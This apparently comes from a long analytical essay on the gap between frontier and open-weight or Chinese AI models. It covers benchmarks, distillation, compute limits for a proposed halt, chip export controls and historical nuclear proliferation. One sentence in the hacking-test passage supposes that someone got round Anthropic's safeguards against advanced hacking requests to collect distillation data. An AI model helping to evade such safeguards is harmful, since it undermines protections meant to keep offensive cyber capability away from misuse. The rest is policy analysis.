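yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the Artificial Analysis index, a weighted average of current tests. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. A model of ability *θ* should score 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))) on a test of difficulty *d*, where *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied Epoch's method to Kimi K3.

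The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar statistical method but includes unpublished tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results for one Z.ai model, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier result. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for particular skills.

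| Follower | Measure | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
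| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's method, early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

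Private tests show larger gaps between models, probably because developers can train for tests they have seen. Cloutier and colleagues note that a company can easily create practice tasks resembling a public benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a public mathematics test, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 per cent against 78. Training for the test may not fully explain why the gap was larger on the private test, because the public test was also too easy to separate the two models.

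Percentages can be especially misleading for this reason. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. When the best models all score above 95 per cent, a three-point difference may hide many months of work.

Release dates can also hide part of the gap. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger by that difference. A follower's model may also need more chips or more reasoning to get the same score, which most benchmarks don't measure. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models also do less well on long tasks and unusual tests.

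The formula also measures the time since the leaders were where the follower is now, which can be shorter than the time the follower needs to reach the leaders' present level. scaling01 estimated this second period at about eight and a half months for Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. If the leaders are speeding up, the formula will make the follower seem closer than it is.

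However, followers have caught up with particular advances faster each time. Cloutier and colleagues compare three periods, early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that open models matched the first closed model in about half the time in each period as in the one before. In the agent period this took five to six months. This is compatible with a steady gap, because the leaders had moved on by the time the followers caught up. The gap in 2027 also depends on chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could be nine months under tighter American controls.

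### How know-how spreads

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer a lot of ability cheaply. DeepSeek trained another company's 32-billion-parameter model on answers from R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

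Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fourfold saving would still be at a 2.5-to-one disadvantage. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, similarly thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. Other companies defended distillation as a normal way to improve models in the open-weights letter they signed in July. American officials have considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories over distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

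Hacking tests give some indication of how much followers can do without distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, while the best American models completed 28.5. Across 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved about 20 times. The Decoder suggested that K3 might lack these skills because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the answers would be missing from any data Moonshot had collected.

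Four months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 at hacking simulated company networks. If the safeguards kept hacking out of the distilled data, Moonshot must have got the skill some other way, most likely through its own reinforcement learning. Alternatively, somebody may have got round the safeguards, or general programming skill may have carried over to hacking. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a leading Chinese company can work out part of the know-how by itself.

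Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which published ideas failed at scale and roughly how long a problem took to solve. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but the richest companies also hire from everyone else. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

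A thief can steal a finished model or the know-how for making one. Code, training logs and records of failed experiments would help more than the model itself with building a successor, though the thief would need skilled people to interpret them. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres, one of the least public areas of AI know-how.

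How much each channel would carry in future depends on what the leaders do:

| Channel | If the leaders stopped publishing | If the leaders stopped advancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and code | A small loss, since closed companies already reveal little about their newest methods and followers publish for one another | Old papers would help until followers caught up |
| Open weights | Little change, because followers release most of the best ones | Anyone could go on improving the models already released |
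| Staff | Recruits would become more valuable as a source of unpublished methods | Recruits would bring less that was new each year |
| Theft | More tempting | The last model and its records would still be worth stealing |
| Distillation | No change while the leaders sold access to their models | Followers could approach the last model on sale, but would need their own methods to pass it |
| Proof that something is possible | No change while the leaders released products | Followers would have to discover for themselves which harder goals were achievable |

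Secrecy about methods would therefore slow the followers less than it might seem. To cut off distillation, leaders would have to restrict who uses their models, which would cost them revenue.

### When AI supplies the expertise

Judgement about which experiments to run is the part of the know-how that papers convey least well. A developer with good judgement wastes less compute on dead ends. If a model can supply that judgement, a team may need fewer experienced researchers.

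*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. It used eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, described each experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, wrote the program, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The Researcher then chose the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison.

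Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same Coder and the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard. To compare a model with that attempt, they took the lower of the two final scores and calculated:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach that score / model's chip hours to reach it

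A model that needs 20 hours to reach what took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Best human attempt on each task | 1.00 | |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.33 to 1.49 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

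Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, open-weight models would take about six months to get from GLM 5.3's level to Opus 5.5's, though this estimate is rough because the intervals are wide.

The open-weight results matter most for the spread of know-how because nobody can withdraw GLM 5.3, whereas a company can refuse to let a rival use Opus 5.5. On these tasks, a team that relied on GLM 5.3's judgement would need about 1.7 times as much chip time as the best expert (1/0.59). A team with spare chips and no such expert might accept that. It would also need a good programmer, since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 helped GLM 5.3 in the test.

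The tasks were much tidier than work at the frontier, since each fitted on one chip and had a quick, reliable score. In a variant of four tasks where the models could not see how they would be scored, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a new component. None of the human submissions had one either, and most of them combined known methods too. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance, because they rarely repeated an experiment.

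The study also did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for the researchers' agreement with one another. So AI can already supply some of the judgement a new team lacks, but there is little evidence that it can set the direction of a frontier laboratory or keep a huge cluster running.

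AI that does research could spread know-how and widen the lead at the same time. Newcomers get competent advice from it, but the leaders can use their best models before anyone else and run more copies of them. Epoch AI thinks this could increase the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### A test of the premise

The clearest test would be whether a team with plenty of chips could match a current frontier model on private tests without any former employees of the leading companies and without training on their models' outputs. If it could, the know-how would be public in the sense that both arguments require. Secrecy could then do little to slow anyone, and the leaders' advantage would come mainly from chips. One failure would prove less, since the team might be badly run, but repeated failures by capable teams would show that something essential was missing from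 the public record.

No existing case meets these conditions. Olmo 3 is open enough for outsiders to check, but it used distillation and aimed at a smaller size. Academics founded Z.ai, but outsiders cannot inspect all its training data. Even a careful team would struggle to exclude other models' outputs, because the web now contains so many of them. It could limit its training data to text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and compete only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where recent facts matter less.

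A long slowdown by the leaders would provide a second test. If they released nothing stronger for a year, and Chinese models kept improving at the same pace and passed the leaders' last release, that would show that Chinese developers can find the next steps themselves.

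## How long a shortage of computing power can hold back those who know how

A team that knows how to train a frontier model still needs chips. Governments can control chips far more easily than knowledge, because a training method can be copied and emailed, while a chip is a single physical object. Few firms make the best chips, and a frontier run uses so many at once that it needs a huge site. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A site that draws a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

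Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, in early 2023. Fivefold annual growth since then would put the largest runs of late 2026 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That estimate is probably too high, because growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that companies found they could gain more from post-training. If costs kept to their trend and a frontier run cost $300 million at the start of 2026, one at the end of the year would cost about $1 billion. Companies spend far more than that on experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

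A much smaller run is still hard to hide. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would occupy about 58,000 H100s for 100 days if each sustained 10^15 operations a second. The chips would cost about $1.8 billion at 2025 prices.

But 58,000 H100s are a small part of what factories now produce. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Anyone who diverted 3 per cent of that output would have enough for the run. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every chip.

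### How better methods erode a limit

A legal limit on training compute stays where it is while researchers find ways to do more with less. If better methods cut the compute a capability needs by a factor of *g* each year, a requirement of *C*₀ today becomes *C*(*t*) = *C*₀/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The capability becomes legal when *C*(*t*) falls to the limit *L*, which takes

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*L*) / ln *g* years

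Suppose a dangerous capability today needs 500 times the limit, as the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP does. A government could keep that run illegal by lowering the limit each year, as Yudkowsky suggests, until ordinary computers were powerful enough to do it. The last column shows when a single H100 could do the whole run in a year.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Capability falls below a fixed limit | One H100 could train it in a year |
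| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 24 years | 37 years |
| 3 | 5.7 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |

The window for enforcing a halt closes in every row, but at very different speeds. Threefold gains would leave time to negotiate a treaty and keep it in force for several years. With tenfold gains, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would fail within months of coming into force unless it also slowed research. Scher and colleagues propose research limits for this reason. The first row shows what such limits might achieve, but nobody has tried them on AI, so its figure of 1.3 is only an illustration.

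If limits on research are effective, delaying them shortens the halt. Suppose governments wait a year while *g* is 3, and then bring it down to 1.3. During that year, the capability's requirement falls from 500 times the limit to 167 times. The treaty would then last 19.5 years instead of 23.7, about four years less. If *g* is 10 during the year of waiting, the treaty would last almost nine years less. This is a better argument for acting early than the claim that costs are falling, because nobody can make researchers forget a method they have found.

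The same arithmetic counts against the claim that nobody can hold the technology back, because a delay of several years is long compared with the leads of a few months that companies compete for. Both sides also have to guess *C*₀. If the true figure is a tenth of the guess, the limit fails about two years sooner with threefold annual gains, and almost nine years sooner with 1.3-fold gains.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

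MIRI's threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 230 language models and used statistics to separate the effect of a model's size and data from that of how recent it was. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold each year and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

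The later models in such a collection are also much larger, so the effect of time is hard to isolate. If a new design helps only in large models, a single yearly figure can make the gain look available to everyone.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, checked the figure by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to do equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. Including other papers' estimates for data, tokenizers and the mixture of experts raised the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

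Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of larger models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gave a 352-fold gain. Better balancing model size and the amount of training data added a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

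The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably. The direction of the result is easier to trust. If many gains depend on scale, a halt that caps compute would also slow the progress that erodes the cap. Researchers limited to small runs could overlook a method that only works in large ones.

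At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and his co-authors think the gain may have been only 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year. That happens to be close to the hoped-for effect of research limits, but it doesn't predict what a halt would do, because MIRI's limit is a hundred million times higher than 10^16 FLOP. That leaves plenty of room to show that a new design works.

Much of the progress in training efficiency comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, pairing published model recipes and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for the same test scores 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were largely independent, so the combined reduction was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Clean data may help large models less, because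 they have room to learn from poor text too. Even so, a research ban that covered network design but allowed work on data could miss much of the progress.

The highest estimate comes from a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. It concerns the progress of followers, who want to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, and this is the right quantity for judging a legal limit. But the estimate is based on benchmark scores, which followers can raise by practising for the tests or by adding reasoning training. A reader commenting on the post accepted that the cost of a given score might fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the progress in methods.

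| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time for a 500-fold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | Predicting text, very small models | 1.35 | 21 years |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as compute grew | Predicting text, extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 | 8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, historical models | 2.8 | 6 years |
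| Forum post and discussion | Benchmark scores reached by followers | 16 to 60 | 1.5 to 2.2 years |

The estimates near two or three are the best supported for pretraining before 2024. They are probably too low now, because they leave out most of what companies have since learned about reinforcement learning. The forum estimates include some of the gains from reinforcement learning, but also other gains that disappear on a private test.

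The leading companies' own gains are rumoured to be about tenfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how a company would calculate such a figure and illustrates the method with invented numbers. If the company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, the gain is 3.3-fold. Part of that gain may come from the larger run, so the company should also try the new methods at its 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

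Davidson concludes that growing budgets inflate the companies' figures only slightly. Gundlach and his co-authors found a much larger effect, but the two results are compatible. Gundlach's team compared modern methods with a design from before 2017, and a small bias each year adds up over a decade.

The formula also assumes that *g* stays constant, which it may not if AI takes over the research. If the yearly gain started at threefold and doubled every year, to sixfold and then twelvefold, a 500-fold fall would take 3.3 years instead of 5.7. Davidson asks whether this acceleration could continue with a fixed stock of chips. It could if each improvement in methods sped up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

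### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presented evidence that progress had sped up sharply. It reported how well OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

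This does not mean that *g* has risen sevenfold, because a company can lower its models' perplexity with more chips, better data or better methods. Outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing the compute behind each model. The sample of code is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

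gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use the chips it had acquired in the meantime. The dates fit, because OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. Mowshowitz also points out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

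If gw is right, the faster rate will not last, but the episode still counts against a halt that restricts only training, because it would be a small example of the overhang that critics of a halt fear. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that unused methods could leak or be stolen, which would speed up developers who had not accepted the limit.

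### The price of running a model

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the compute needed to train it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall a year from the combined effects of competition, better hardware and better methods.

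Competition can lower the price of a model without making it any easier to train, so these figures can mislead when people use them as *g*, as they sometimes do. With *g* at 13, a 500-fold fall would take only 2.4 years. A company may even spend more on training to make its model cheaper to run, because a small model trained on far more data than usual can match a larger one and costs less each time somebody uses it. Patel and Han say that companies train some frontier models on up to 100 times the normal amount of data for this reason.

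Once somebody has trained a model, who can use its capabilities depends more on the cost of running it than on the cost of training it. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A shortage of training chips barely affects the people who run these models.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

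Falling training costs help both small and large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more developers afford to train a model of a given ability, while the performance effect lets each developer train a better model with the same money.

Training a program to identify objects in photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford it, but a laboratory with $1,000 to spend could build a much better one.

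For language models, suppose better methods give a threefold gain each year. Chips also deliver 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a dollar spent on training goes about 4.5 times as far. Compare three developers with fixed yearly budgets:

| Budget | Time to match what $1 billion buys today |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | Now |
| $100 million | 1.5 years |
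| $1 million | 4.6 years |

By the time the smallest developer reaches today's frontier, the largest can do a thousand times more with its billion. In reality, the leaders have also raised their spending about 3.5-fold a year, which widens the gap further. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore get steadily closer to today's frontier while falling further behind the leaders.

Advocates of building and advocates of a halt draw different conclusions from the same trend because of the two effects. The performance effect helps a careful leader, who will usually meet a new danger first and have some time to respond. The access effect worries people who want a halt, since a model that could end civilization would be just as dangerous if its maker were five years behind the leader.

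Pilz and his co-authors note that leaders lose their advantage when they reach a performance ceiling, a point beyond which better models are no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits reached one in the early 2000s. A halt would impose a similar ceiling by law. The leaders would have to stop there while better methods and cheaper chips let others catch up. A halt without research limits would therefore gradually increase the number of developers at the frontier, any of whom could restart the race.

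A shortage of chips also offers little protection against small specialised models. The original AlphaFold needed only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A similar tool for designing pathogens could stay far below any compute limit meant for language models.

### Compute that limits on pretraining miss

Developers can also make a model more capable after pretraining, by giving it more reinforcement learning or letting it work longer on each problem. For example, Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has advanced 14 points a year on that index since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 22 points takes about a year and a half.

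Before reasoning models, the frontier advanced by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the acceleration to the months when companies expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute per answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it may not measure the skills the new training teaches.

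In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Newer models' scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the whole open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move money and people from pretraining to the methods still allowed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss as the limit.

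MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of the problem by restricting post-training as well. But it still lets people run existing models in monitored data centres, where they can use very large amounts of compute. A model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, could write about five trillion tokens with 10^24 FLOP, the most the treaty would allow for one training run. That is enough for about five million attempts at hard problems, at a million tokens per attempt.

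Running a model for longer does not change its weights, so it cannot replace training indefinitely. But many copies could do research, including into better training methods. Larsen and his co-authors think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, limits on the size of new models might come too late to keep *g* low, and inspectors would also have to check what existing models were being used for.

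Epoch AI estimates that the chips in use could run 4.6 times as much work by AI agents as a year earlier, although their raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Capacity for agents grew faster because their speed also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, which a limit expressed in FLOP does not account for.

### What chip controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the best available test of how a chip shortage affects people who know how to use the chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has the computing power of about 105,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2.

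This is a large disadvantage at the frontier, but it would not keep China below a limit like MIRI's. If Horinger's chips were all used for a single run for 100 days at the same efficiency as H100s, they could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the run in the earlier example. Export controls can therefore slow a rival with a large economy and its own chip industry, but they cannot force it to stop. A halt would require China's consent, or at least inspectors inside its data centres.

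The gap in models is also smaller than the gap in chips. Compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, so a 14-fold shortage equals a lag of about 20 months, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. The comparison is crude because it uses only each country's largest site. American companies also need much of their capacity to serve customers, and Chinese developers have saved compute through better methods and distillation. Some have rented Nvidia chips in other countries without having to import them.

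The US government restricted this renting in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips.

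A longer release cycle would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases the average is six months, which would add about three months to the gap. An average gap of seven months would then become ten, close to the nine months that Ahmed gives for tighter controls. With fewer chips, the new models would probably also start further behind. However, the rule is only a few weeks old, so nobody has yet measured its effect, and a company that wants the rule relaxed or more support from its own government has reason to stress the harm.

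If new methods work best in large models, as Gundlach and his co-authors found, a developer with few chips also gains less from reading the same paper than one with many, and has fewer chances to discover such methods itself. Followers can partly avoid this problem by copying what the leaders have shown to work, but it would hold them back as soon as they tried to overtake the leaders.

### Measurements that would settle the rate

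Companies already hold much of the data needed to estimate *g*. Davidson wants them to publish how well each year's methods perform at the previous year's training budget. Those figures would show how fast progress would continue if compute stopped growing, which advocates of a halt most need to know. In the 500-fold example, a compute limit would be useful for more than a decade if the gain were near 1.5-fold a year, even without restrictions on research. If the gain were near tenfold, the limit would last less than three years.

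Without relying on the companies, outsiders could measure what followers can do. Every year, a university could train a model with 10^22 FLOP, using the best public methods and no outputs from other models, and give it the same private tests. Each run would take sixteen H100s about a week. The university could then work out how much less compute the new methods needed to match the previous year's score. A government laboratory could repeat the exercise at 10^24 FLOP to check whether the gains grow with scale.

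OpenAI's next few models will help show which explanation for the 2026 jump is right. If the company was working through a two-year backlog, perplexity should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is now speeding up the research, the fast decline should continue after the backlog is gone. It would be much easier to tell which is happening if OpenAI also published how much compute each model used.

The best measure of the effect of chip controls will be the gap between American and Chinese models on private tests at the end of 2027. A gap of a year or more would suggest that losing rented chips had set Chinese developers back, particularly if companies in other countries without such limits had kept up better. If the gap stayed near seven months while the rule was well enforced, the shortage would matter less than either Amodei or the advocates of a halt assume.

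## Whether technologies that people knew how to build have been held back before

A shortage of chips can delay AI development, but a halt lasting decades would also require people to refrain from building AI once they had the knowledge and the means. The argument for building depends on the assumption that somebody always goes ahead. There are several historical counterexamples, although in most of them restraint was not the only reason the technology was held back.

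### A bomb designed from open sources

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one using only unclassified information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the analysts' term for whichever state would get the bomb next. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression.

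The work took about three person-years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the experiment. The physicists chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts, over the simpler design of the Hiroshima bomb. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that their bomb would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck.

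By 1967, then, a few good physicists could design a basic atomic bomb from published sources. But all three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers did not.

Building it would have been a much larger job. By the experiment's estimates, a reactor and the plants to process its plutonium would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and $10 million a year. That would be enough for five to ten bombs a year. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the project would also need specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage large construction projects.

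### What the drawings left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even a complete set of drawings leaves a team with a great deal to learn. The two sociologists interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. The version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives these dates:

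| Country | Programme began | First bomb | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known help with the design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no detailed design |
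| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |
| Iraq | mid-1970s | None by 1991 | | Equipment bought abroad |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet leader of the work asked for 70 people for his design centre but needed many times more. The British could not stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly as they set, and eventually filled the gaps with PVC tape. Pakistan reportedly received the design of a bomb that China had already tested, but still needed several years to master implosion.

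The dates are weak evidence by themselves, because most of each programme's effort went into producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and some governments were in more of a hurry than others. Britain took as long as France, although it had people who had helped to make the original bomb and France had no such designers. The teams' technical problems are better evidence. They mostly struggled with casting, machining and detonators, which physics textbooks did not cover. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and weapons software and had a large technical workforce, but it still lacked people with the right skills. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 also set it back.

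A skill that exists only in people can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, later teams would have to reinvent much of the work, even if they had the old documents. They call this "uninvention". In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, they estimate that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers.

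They also give reasons not to expect too much from the erosion of skills. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, and the nuclear power and explosives industries would keep many of the skills alive. A group content with a crude weapon might need less skill than any national programme has used. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less after the first success. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than the Americans. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore includes the erosion of skills as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the institutions and supplies that support the weapons.

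### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. At the start of 2026 there were nine, with about 12,187 weapons between them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

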